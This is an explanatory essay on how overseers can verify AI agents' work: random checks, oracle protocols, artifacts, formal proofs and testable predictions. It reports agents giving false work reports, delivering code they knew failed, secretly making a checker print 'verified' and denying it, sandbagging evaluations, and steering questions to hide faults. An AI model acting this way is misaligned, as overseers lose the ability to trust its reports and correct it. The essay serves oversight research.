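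In each round the organizer draws one requirement at random and asks the agent for the relevant records and the comparison of times. The check passes only if the cited records match the originals and the requirement holds. If the schedule contains a single conflict, the organizer has one chance in 100 of drawing it, so *q* is 0.99. When the organizer carries out checks correctly 90% of the time, the combined bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. Reaching an evidence value of 20 then takes 332 passed checks, compared with 299 for an organizer who never makes a mistake.

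Random sampling is a poor way to review the schedule because one conflict affects only one of the 100 requirements, and an organizer who makes no errors could find any conflict by checking each requirement once. But a single wrong entry in a matrix product changes the outcome of the check for at least half of all possible coin tosses. Much of the theory of interactive proofs is about rewriting claims so that any error, however small, shows up in many places.

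Based on this comparison, an overseer can ask of any proposed check what fraction of the possible requests would reveal a false claim if the error were as hard to notice as possible. If only one in 100 would, a handful of passes is very weak evidence that the claim is true. An overseer needs fewer passes when faults come in clusters. If any faulty schedule had to contain at least ten violated requirements, the same organizer would need only 32 passes. But the organizer would have to know about that minimum in advance, and an agent trying to hide a conflict would make sure there was only one.

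### Questions that follow the conversation

A good questioner usually follows up on whatever sounds wrong. In the schedule review, the organizer might ask about Lee, hear that the panel has moved, and ask for the new time. Follow-up questions can find a conflict much faster than random draws, but they don't carry the same guarantee, because the agent's answers influence which questions are asked next.

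Suppose the schedule's only conflict is that two afternoon workshops are booked into the same room. The agent could describe the morning programme hesitantly, inviting questions, and mention the afternoon briefly and confidently. The organizer then asks 20 sensible questions about the morning, and the schedule passes every one. A false claim is certain to pass these questions, so *q* is 1 and the passes provide no evidence, although the organizer probably feels more confident after each one.

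Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing in random checks at a rate chosen before each round, a method they call *anchoring*. With probability λ, the organizer draws a requirement at random from the full list, and otherwise it asks a question based on the conversation. The agent sees only the request and cannot tell how the organizer chose it. If a random check catches a false claim with probability at least ρ, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − λρ, even if the other questions catch nothing. Allowing for the overseer's mistakes, the bound is 1 − *c*λρ.

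The guarantee becomes more expensive as random checks become rarer. These are the numbers of passed checks that an overseer who is right 90% of the time needs for a 5% error limit:

| Share of requests chosen at random | Matrix product | Schedule with 100 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 332 |
| Half | 12 | 665 |
| One in five | 32 | 1,663 |

Anchoring is practical when the check is strong. An overseer reviewing a matrix product can devote half of its requests to its own suspicions and still finish in 12 rounds. For the schedule, where review was already impractical, anchoring makes it even less feasible. The table leaves out what follow-up questions contribute because nobody has a bound for them. In practice, a shrewd question may expose a conflict in the second round, which ends the review. Follow-up questions are therefore valuable for rejecting false claims, but the case for accepting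 a claim has to rest on the random checks.

An overseer trained to ask questions would face the same problem, because its requests would depend on the conversation and an agent that had interacted with it often enough might learn to influence them. Reserving a fixed share of requests for random checks would preserve some guarantee, even if no one analysed how the overseer chooses the rest.

### How longer reviews reject true claims

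More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. An honest agent may cite the wrong record, or the overseer may misread the right one, and a single failure ends the review. If an honest agent gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, the probability that a true claim survives *n* rounds is only guaranteed to be at least (*ac*)^*n*.

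If the overseer is right 90% of the time and the agent always answers perfectly, a true matrix product has at least a 0.9^6, or 53%, chance of passing all six checks. This overseer needed only one extra check to guard against false claims, but may reject almost half of the true ones. The acceptance rate could be higher, because not every mistake makes a correct product look wrong, but the overseer cannot count on that. To guarantee accepting 90% of true products with five checks, the overseer would have to carry out each check correctly about 98% of the time.

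The two goals conflict severely under the schedule. If the overseer is right 90% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives all 332 checks is less than one in a trillion. Raising that guarantee to 80% would require an overseer who is right about 99.93% of the time.

The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum length for a review, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. Sometimes the range between them is wide. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, *q* is 0.2, the overseer begins at 98.5% reliability and loses a tenth of a percentage point each round, and it may accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any review of 2 to 11 checks meets both limits. In other cases the minimum exceeds the maximum, so no number of checks will work. The overseer then needs a better check or a tool that makes the existing check easier to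 carry out.

Splitting a large check into small ones can help if people make fewer mistakes on the small ones. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to review a claimed product of 20 × 20 matrices, both requiring the same total effort. The reviewer can multiply the matrices directly, which settles the claim if done without mistakes, or run five Freivalds checks. The goal is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

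Direct multiplication misses the first target. The reviewer has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the long calculation, so a false claim has up to a 6.2% chance of being accepted. The five checks meet both targets, giving a false claim at most a 3.3% chance of being accepted and a true claim at least a 91.1% chance. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. These results depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If direct multiplication is half as hard as Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets both targets.

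### When the standard is human judgement

So far, the overseer could check answers against fixed records or exact arithmetic. But a lawyer has to judge whether a passage in a legal contract is acceptable, and a long contract may raise thousands of such questions. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi asked whether an overseer could verify such work by questioning a single agent and consulting the lawyer only a few times.

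They treat the task as a computation that sometimes consults an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The oracle could be a person's judgement or a database such as the web. A person's answers define what is correct, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, where a person carries out the checks and may get them wrong. The overseer is an efficient algorithm that tries to consult the person as little as possible.

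The classical methods don work with oracles, because they rewrite a computation as equations in which a single error spreads widely, and nobody can rewrite a lawyer's judgement that way. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan also proved in 2025 that no protocol with a single agent can efficiently verify every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, an overseer who skips any of them may miss the wrong one, as with the lone conflict in the schedule. Debate avoids this obstacle by assuming that one of the two debaters is honest and can point to the error. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption and restrict the kind of task instead.

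Their main restriction is to *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. To make a robust computation give a false result, an agent must falsify more than that fraction of the answers, and random sampling will probably find some of the false ones.

1. The agent carries out the whole task and records every question to the oracle along with the answer.
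2. It sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot alter the record later.
3. It proves, with an existing method from cryptography, that it has a record matching the fingerprint and that the answers in the record lead to the claimed result.
4. The overseer picks entries at random, has the agent reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle to see whether the answers match.

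Suppose a task involves 10,000 judgements and ε is 1%. If the result is false, more than 100 of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that a sample of 200 misses all of them is at most 13%, and a sample of 299 brings this below 5%. The same sample size would be enough for a task with ten million judgements. The arithmetic is the same as for the schedule, where 299 draws were wasteful because the whole list had only 100 items. Sampling is useful when the record is long and any false result must involve many wrong entries.

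Chen and colleagues also cover another kind of oracle, whose answers follow a *low-degree polynomial*. A polynomial is a formula built from powers of a variable, and its degree is the highest power. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the overseer picks a point at random from a billion possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching the true one there. The agent therefore commits to polynomials that encode its questions and the oracle's answers, and the overseer tests them at one random point with a single question to the oracle.

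| Kind of task | Dishonest agents covered | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions settled in advance | Any, however powerful | About 1/ε |
| Robust, with *d* stages of questions that depend on earlier answers | Any, however powerful | About *d*/ε |
| Robust, using cryptography | Those with limited computing power | About 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, using cryptography | Those with limited computing power | 1 |

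The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. Protocols that hold only against agents with limited computing power are called *arguments* rather than proofs. They assume, without proof, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the agent to solve. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether oversight should depend on such assumptions when AI is bringing them under increasing scrutiny. In October 2026, for example, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard some problems are, and OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

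Guan and colleagues' own protocol for robust computations needs no cryptography, because it restores the agent to an earlier saved state between questions. When they implemented it and tested it on computations with up to 67 million questions to the oracle, the overseer asked a median of about 76 questions and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. A sample this small can be enough only if a false result would require a large share of the answers to be wrong.

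### How many tasks qualify

The value of these protocols depends on how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that tasks based on human judgement should be robust, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would mean little. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Redundant judgements protect against occasional human error, but they may not make a task robust in the required sense. For example, a contract with 2,000 clauses might be acceptable only if every clause is, with five lawyers judging each one. If a single clause is harmful and all five lawyers would say so, the agent has to falsify just three of the 10,000 judgements to reverse the result. The computation therefore tolerates at most two changed answers, and checking a sample large enough to catch three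 would save almost no work. Redundancy works better when the result is a broad average, such as a score for the overall quality of the drafting. Many safety questions are harder because they resemble the search for one harmful clause. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

The low-degree setting has a similar gap. A standard technique can convert a database into a polynomial, but the overseer must then be able to get values at points that match no database entry. If the values come from human judgement, nobody can supply one for a point between two clauses. Chen and colleagues present the result as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could imitate.

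*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers a way around both restrictions. The lawyer, or whoever answers the agent's questions, attaches a digital signature to each answer. The agent cannot forge a signature, so the overseer can confirm that a judgement is genuine without asking for it again. This works for any computation that consults an oracle, however fragile, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But the lawyer has to make every judgement at least once while the agent does the work, and the overseer must trust the lawyer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. The method suits work in which the agent consults people or laboratories anyway and the danger is that the agent will misreport their answers.

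All of these protocols start from a written description of the computation. The overseer may be far too slow to carry it out, but knows which steps would make the result correct. Chen and colleagues name tasks without such a description as an open problem, and these include much of what people would most like to delegate. The agent can still use a method that nobody understands, provided some procedure can settle whether its answer is right. A proof assistant can check a proof however the agent found it, and the overseer can compare the new sorting routine's output with the old one's. But if an agent recommends one research programme over another because it is more likely to lead to a cure, the overseer has no list of requirements to sample from and no computation to verify.

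## Asking for artifacts and tests

Even when there is no computation to verify, an agent that reports finished work has usually produced some evidence of it. A coding agent, for example, has changed files, run commands and passed some tests. Developers often read only the agent's *work report*, its account of what it did and achieved, before accepting the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these reports contain false or unsupported claims.

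Researchers searched SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. To find clear cases, they looked for conversations in which a user challenged a claim in a report and the agent then admitted that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. They compared each claim with the agent's records and could classify 339 of the claims.

In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. One agent passed 225 tests and announced "Done" after uploading its changes to a different branch from the one awaiting review. In 13%, the agent misreported something it had observed. One reported "All clean" because a code-checking tool had printed a line that showed only that the tool had run. In 12%, the agent gave a technical explanation that was wrong or that it had not established. In 8%, it credited real evidence to the wrong thing, as when it called a new version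 healthy in production although the health check had examined the old one. Some claims belong to more than one category.

The overstatements were mostly claims that a job was complete when a required part was missing (110 claims) or that the code handled a condition it did not handle (71). In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of more than it showed. One agent had tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

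Users had noticed all these errors, so the cases cannot show how common such errors are. Yang and colleagues therefore checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

Most of these agents had done real work and could have proved it. If the overseer had asked the first agent for its test results, it would have received 225 genuine passes, which would not have shown that the changes were in the wrong place. An overseer has to ask for evidence about the claim itself, which in this case means looking at what the branch under review now contains.

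Telling a model which errors to look for seems to help it catch unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave a model a report and its records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. A detector built on the same model, but told to check for each of the four kinds of error, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the instructions may not account for the whole gain.

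### What each artifact can settle

| Request | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and changes | What the agent delivered, and where | Whether it works | Seconds to fetch, but possibly hours of expert reading |
| Execution record | Which commands ran, in what order, and what they returned | Whether the finished work still matches the record | Low for a search, high for a full reading |
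| Reproducible test | How the work behaves on the tested inputs | Every other input and condition | One run, plus the effort of working out what the test covers |
| Data sources | Whether a reported figure matches its source | Whether the source is right and complete | One lookup per figure |
| Formal proof | That a formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions | Whether the statement is the intended one | Little computing time, plus expert reading of the statement |

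An overseer often needs two of these at once. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asked it to track February spending and update a savings report. The finished report listed total Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The report and the execution record each look fine alone, so an overseer can find the error only by comparing them.

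Overseers can automate some of these comparisons. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, the programmer nikomatsakis (2026) has agents write an evidence file for each requirement that lists the code and tests they relied on and explains why they think the requirement is met. A lightweight automatic check confirms that the listed inputs are accurate, and it fails if any of them later changes, which forces the agent to reconsider. No program can check the reasons, but another agent can review them later for mistakes.

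### One request from start to verdict

Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, includes one about eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The agent has to write code that finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and its eigenvector, for any matrix of real numbers up to 10 × 10, faster than a standard library does. One agent wrote fast code that got full marks on the benchmark, but a system built by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* found that the code was wrong.

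First, a language model lists the conditions that finished work must meet, using only the task and a description of the starting files. It never sees the agent's report, so the agent cannot persuade it that passing the supplied tests is enough. Here the main condition, taken directly from the task, is that multiplying the matrix by the returned vector must give nearly the same result as multiplying λ by that vector.

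A second model checks whether the list is missing something by trying to describe faulty work that would meet every condition. It also checks whether the list is too strict by trying to describe correct work that would fail one. If any of its objections is still unanswered after a fixed number of rounds, the claim remains unverified.

Next, the system requires any claim that a command ran, or returned a certain result, to point to an entry in the record of the agent's commands and their results. Each entry has a digital fingerprint, which a program recomputes to confirm that it matches. The record establishes what happened during the work but not whether the delivered code is correct, so the system does not accept it as evidence for any condition about the finished product.

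For those conditions, the system tests the product itself. One model proposes a procedure, a second runs it in a copy of the finished environment, and a third checks whether the procedure tested the condition. After trying 4,083 matrices, the system found one on which the eigenvector code failed.

The bug was in a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the code returned the vector (*b*, λ − *a*), which is correct in exact arithmetic. In the failing example, *a* and *b* were both about −5.4 × 10^23, *c* was −0.53 and *d* was 0.93. The true λ differs from *a* by less than one, but at this size the numbers the computer can represent are about 67 million apart. It therefore stored λ and *a* as the same number, and their difference came out as zero. After rescaling, the code returned (−1, 0). Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives a second entry of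 0.53, but multiplying λ by it gives a second entry of 0, so the condition fails.

Finally, an ordinary program works out the verdict by fixed rules, and no language model can award a pass. The work is "refuted" if a required condition conclusively fails, and "verified" only if every condition holds on decisive evidence. Intermediate verdicts cover weaker evidence, checks that the system could not carry out, and checks that went wrong. A crashed check never counts in the agent's favour. The system refuted the eigenvector code and saved the failing matrix so that anyone could repeat the test.

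The benchmark missed the fault because its correctness tests restarted the random number generator each time, so they checked only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generated 100 more of each size but never checked the answers. Sun and colleagues call the agent's solution reward hacking, which may be harsh, since few users will need the eigenvectors of such a lopsided matrix. But the agent had run its own stress test, seen the same condition fail on a 2 × 2 matrix, and delivered the code anyway. An overseer who asked for the log of every test, including the failures, could have found that failure with a text search.

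### What the checking costs

Sun and colleagues also used the system to choose among recorded attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, five per task. The choice mattered on 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of these, compared with 24 when the same model scored transcripts without running any checks. However, a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and ties are more likely with a handful of verdicts than with finely graded scores.

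Checking each attempt took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three. In another experiment, the system checked an agent's claims during the work and sent back any counterexamples. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took about ten times as long. There was no comparison with an agent that spent as long working alone, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

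*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* presents a cheaper system, Sauron. One model retrieves small portions of the files and the execution record and proposes claims about them. A separate step compares each claim with its source, and the system can only reach a verdict that the confirmed claims support. The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks, each with about 26 written criteria, such as whether the agent had consulted a particular account before reporting a total. Sauron is cheaper partly because people had already decided what to check.

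Sauron flagged 97% of the criteria that human graders considered unmet, and 94% of its flags were right. The best rival, Gandalf, which inspects the files but not the execution record, scored 94% and 90% on the same measures. Sauron cost about $3 per task, 23% less than Gandalf. Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in other tasks, including false reports of success. Sauron caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the fault-free versions. Even with the whole execution record, Gandalf caught only 74%, so an overseer that has the evidence may still fail to compare it with the agent's claims.

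Sauron cost 40% less without the step that checks claims against their sources, and its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of accuracy, fell by only 0.03. Without the execution record, the score fell by 0.15. Sauron and the human graders disagreed on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about the evidence. So a model can do most of the checking when people write the criteria in advance, but an overseer that has to work out its own criteria faces a harder problem.

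In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied who should check an agent's work, and when. A harness is the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. They compared 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real faults in software projects). The table shows the average gain in the percentage of tasks solved and the cost, both relative to a harness with no added checking. For end-of-task checks, it includes only the designs that could stop the agent from finishing.

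| Who checks, and when | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench (points) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, told at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| The agent, reminded as it works | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| The agent, refused permission to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 |
| A separate critic, before acceptance | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

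The critic was a single inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which could run its own checks but not change the work. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent then fixed the fault. Finding a failing case took much less skill than some of these agents needed to do the work, which is encouraging for weak overseers.

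Half of the critic designs worked from the task alone, and the other half also used the agent's claims to guide their checks. Ignoring the claims helped in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and hurt in the fourth by 2.2 points. With so few tasks, these differences may be due to chance, so they are little evidence that an overseer should choose its checks before reading the agent's account.

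Showing the critic the full execution record did not consistently help either, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. Sauron's results probably differed because many of its criteria concern how the agent worked, while the coding benchmarks grade only the finished product. An execution record is therefore worth requesting for claims about what the agent did, but testing the product is usually a better way to check whether it works.

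### Formal proofs and what they prove

A formal proof is the strongest artifact an agent can hand over, because a program can check every step. Lance Fortnow reports in the blog post "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a formal proof written for the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. Readers who could never have found the refutation could confirm it with Lean, and Fortnow writes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

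A checker such as Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its formal definitions, but not that those definitions mean what people take them to mean. For example, a theorem about running times needs a definition of a computational step. If that definition allowed unlimited work in one step, fast algorithms would be trivial to construct, and a valid proof would have no bearing on real computers. Someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof but take expertise to understand.

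The same gap affects everyday work with *solvers*, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. Anyone can try out a solution that a solver finds, but there is nothing to inspect when it finds none. A report that no solution exists is often the answer that matters, for example when checking whether an attacker has any route into a system. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers for such answers, assuming that neither the solvers nor the agents could be trusted.

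The solver must supply a certificate with its answer. Suppose the conditions are:

1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

The certificate has two steps. The first cites conditions 1 and 2 to derive that *x* is true. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, which would violate condition 2. The second step cites this result and conditions 3 and 4 to derive a contradiction. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, which violates condition 4. The solver may have searched for hours, but the checker only has to follow the citations. The checker is therefore simple enough for the agents to prove that it never accepts a certificate for a false answer.

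Philipp's agents wrote all the code and proofs. A human reviewed the specifications, which state what each checker must guarantee, and the system then locked them so that the agents could not weaken them. Most kinds of certificate have two separately written checkers. Philipp ran the checkers on 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 programs, which included the checkers themselves. The checkers certified every answer, and the whole process took about 22 minutes, compared with 23 for the original verification. The project also found faults in five solvers and in three existing proof checkers, one of which accepted a false claim from a proof that cited no reasons.

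One solver ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could prove a contradiction from assumptions that no longer applied and report that the problem had no solution. Philipp's checker accepted the proof, which was valid for the problem as the solver had misread it. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem itself, as Philipp's checkers for the program-verification answers do.

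Locking a specification keeps the agents from weakening it, but does not fix a specification that was wrong from the start. One of Philipp's specifications guarantees only that the checker never accepts a bad certificate, so a checker that secretly rejected some good ones would still satisfy it. Many requirements also have no formal version. nikomatsakis gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form, which would require a mathematical definition of "prominent". Finding a proof can also take an agent a long time, and developers will not wait for one if the mistake it rules out would do less harm than the delay.

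### Tests that check too little

Passing a test may mean very little. Philipp planted seven kinds of empty test in the project to see whether its automatic safeguards would catch them, and all seven got through. They included a test that the system skipped, one with nothing in it, and one that compared a file with itself. Philipp then added a check that catches these seven kinds, but it cannot catch a test that runs properly and never reaches the code it is meant to check.

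Agents also write reasonable tests of the wrong requirement. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, one agent had to make a database query faster without changing its results. It confirmed that the results were the same but missed the speed requirement. Another had to fix a document's layout by swapping words for permitted alternatives. It checked that the document compiled, but not whether its substitutions were allowed. Both tests would pass if the overseer reran them, so the overseer should ask which requirement each test covers and which requirements have no test.

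Independent checks can also fail if they rely on material the agent produced. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. The verifier was right to check whether the delivered document was fifth, but it used the agent's own ranking and declared the answer verified. A stronger model in the same role did not vouch for the ranking and gave only a partial verdict. In another task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. Both models checked the recovered contents against the database the agent had repaired, and both approved a wrong answer.

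In both tasks the evidence was genuine, and the verifier examined it carefully. But the comparison could not have exposed the error, because both things being compared contained the agent's mistake. The overseer needs at least one of them to come from a source the agent did not control, such as the original data, a fresh calculation or a test input the overseer chose. Predictions about changed inputs are another way to get an independent comparison.

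An agent may also leave out of its report what the overseer most needs to know. During Philipp's project, an agent instructed to attack the safeguards changed the code that prints the checker's verdict so that, with a certain setting on, it would print "verified" for a rejected proof. The agent said in its final report that it had created nothing, but Philipp found the change in the project's files. An overseer should therefore fetch the files itself and compare them with the earlier version, rather than rely on the agent to list its changes.

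### Overseers who have heard the answer

Suppose a judge has to decide whether an agent moved a database correctly. It opens the new database, confirms that all 200 rows arrived, and passes the work. The same judge then gets the same task with one extra sentence claiming that a domain expert has reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirms that all 200 rows arrived, but it fails the work.

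*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges on five sets of tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. For each piece of work, the researchers recorded the judge's verdict without any hint, then added a false note supporting the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

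Looking at the evidence did not prevent this. When either of the two Claude judges switched to a wrong verdict, in 67% to 75% of cases it had investigated much as before and stated the right conclusion, then overruled itself to agree with the note. These judges also switched more often after longer investigations. That does not prove that investigating made them worse, because difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

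Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on one of the Claude judges. Without them, a false note overturned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts. Requiring the judge to cite a specific piece of evidence for each requirement lowered this only to 16%, while warning it that earlier reviews might be unreliable lowered it to 5%. But the warning also made the judge discount correct notes. When its initial verdict was wrong, an opposing note corrected it 30% of the time without the warning and 12% with it.

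Most of the notes were presented as coming from an expert, whereas an overseer of finished work will usually hear about success from the agent that did it, which judges may trust less. In a related test, a claim from another AI judge influenced judges less than one from an expert, but still substantially. The judges were also easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work on four of the five sets of tasks. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because much of that work came with passing tests, which may make a false claim of success easier to believe.

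These results are the best reason to keep the agent's account away from whoever sets the checks. They also favour how Sun and colleagues' system reaches its verdict, because a program combines the check results and no judge can overrule them. But models still decide whether each check was adequate, and nobody has tested whether a false note would sway those decisions.

### What a missing artifact shows

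Sometimes an overseer asks for a test log or a proof and gets nothing. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses such situations using the principle that an agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. For example, an agent can hide its ability to prove a theorem, but it cannot produce a proof that is beyond its ability. The paper treats evidence in the same way, as certificates that an agent can withhold but not fabricate.

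A proof that passes a sound checker is hard to forge, and so is an input that crashes a program when the overseer runs it. But a test log is only text, and an agent that never ran the tests can write a convincing one. The log becomes hard to forge if the overseer's own system records the commands as they run. Before drawing any conclusion from an artifact, the overseer should work out whether the agent could have forged it, because receiving a forgeable artifact shows little.

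If an agent can't forge the artifact an overseer asks for, failing to produce it is evidence against the agent's report. This evidence is stronger when honest agents can usually produce the artifact. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019) studies tests like this, where an agent's chance of passing depends on what type of agent it is. Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that an agent ran the full set of tests, as it reported, and asks for the system's log. An agent that did not run them has no log. If agents that did run them can supply the log 95% of the time, a missing log lowers the overseer's confidence from 90% to 31%. If they can supply it only half the time, perhaps because the system deletes old logs, confidence falls only to 82%.

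An overseer that ignores this can reject good work. One of Sun and colleagues' tasks required a particular version of a program. The agent had used the right version, but the recording system had garbled the output of the command that printed the version number. The verifier couldn't find the number and declared the work refuted. A stronger model in the same role noticed that other entries in the record could show which version the agent had used, and that the missing line didn't prove the agent wrong. Sun and colleagues' system has a separate "unverified" verdict for such cases. Sanayei and colleagues' system marks a criterion as unmet if it hasn't settled it by the end of its budget. This is safer if accepting bad work is the greater danger, but unfair to an agent whose evidence was merely hard to find.

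A missing artifact is even weaker evidence that the agent *could not* have produced it. Bergemann and colleagues consider a developer that evaluates an AI system and then decides how much freedom to give it. If more capable systems share the developer's aims more closely, the developer can do as well as if it already knew the system's abilities and aims. If more capable systems have aims further from the developer's, evaluation is useless, because a capable system can perform badly to get the treatment meant for a weak one. An overseer gives the agent the same incentive to perform badly if it responds to good evidence with stricter limits.

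Telling the agent before it starts which artifacts it must keep makes a missing artifact easier to interpret. In the test log example, this could raise how often the agent supplies the log from half the time to 95% of the time. Giving the notice takes almost no effort, and a missing log is then a good reason to withhold acceptance until someone reruns the tests.

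## Asking for predictions that can be tested

An artifact shows what an agent has already done. An overseer can also ask the agent to predict what will happen if something changes, then make the change and check the prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a user who listed 14 television shows and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 of its responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from first to last on the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, though the order should not have mattered if popularity had decided the choice.

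To use this as a check, the overseer first has the agent commit to an answer and an explanation of it. The overseer then chooses a change, the agent predicts the result, and the overseer runs the changed case and compares the outcome with the prediction. The change, like the coin tosses in the matrix check, has to be chosen after the agent commits, because an agent that knew the change in advance could tailor its explanation to it.

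Testing an agent's predictions is useful because an overseer can usually run only a few changed cases and would like to rely on the agent's account for the rest. Karvonen and colleagues raise the objection to their own evaluation that a prediction may seem pointless if the overseer can run the case anyway. But if the predictions are correct in the cases the overseer runs, the agent's account deserves somewhat more trust in the others. How much more is uncertain, because the cases that nobody can run may differ in kind from the ones tested.

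### Behaviour, product and world

An agent can predict its own behaviour ("I would have given the same answer without the hint"), the product of its work ("all 242 tests will pass after this edit") or the world ("adding a second model will reduce the error"). Most experiments study predictions about behaviour, although predictions about the product or the world are usually more useful for judging whether the work is right.

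*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan et al., 2026) trained a coding agent to forecast, before each action, whether the next check will pass, and to mark the forecast "trust" or "abstain". In the paper's example, the agent has to fix one failing test out of 242. It forecasts that changing a function's output would fix that test but break the code that calls the function, so it adds a default value instead and correctly forecasts that all 242 tests will pass. Running the tests shows that the code passes them, and the forecast also shows that the agent knew it would.

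The training discourages guessing. The agent gains α if a forecast it trusts is right and loses γ = α*q*/(1 − *q*) if it is wrong, where *q* is a target accuracy. If the target is 80%, the penalty for a wrong forecast is four times the reward for a right one, so the agent can expect to gain from trusting a forecast only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Abstaining carries a small fixed penalty, which stops the agent from abstaining every time. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training, and the agent solved 6.2 percentage points more of the SWE-bench Verified tasks than one trained without forecasts. But this agent chose its own actions and had no reason to hide anything, so the experiment does not show that forecasts would expose a dishonest agent.

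Predictions about the world are harder, even for honest agents. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five frontier models how each of 269 proposed changes would affect a machine-learning program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results and underestimated the large changes. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models predicted 14% to 26% of experimental outcomes correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered infeasible, whereas the models showed no similar ability to identify which of their predictions were reliable.

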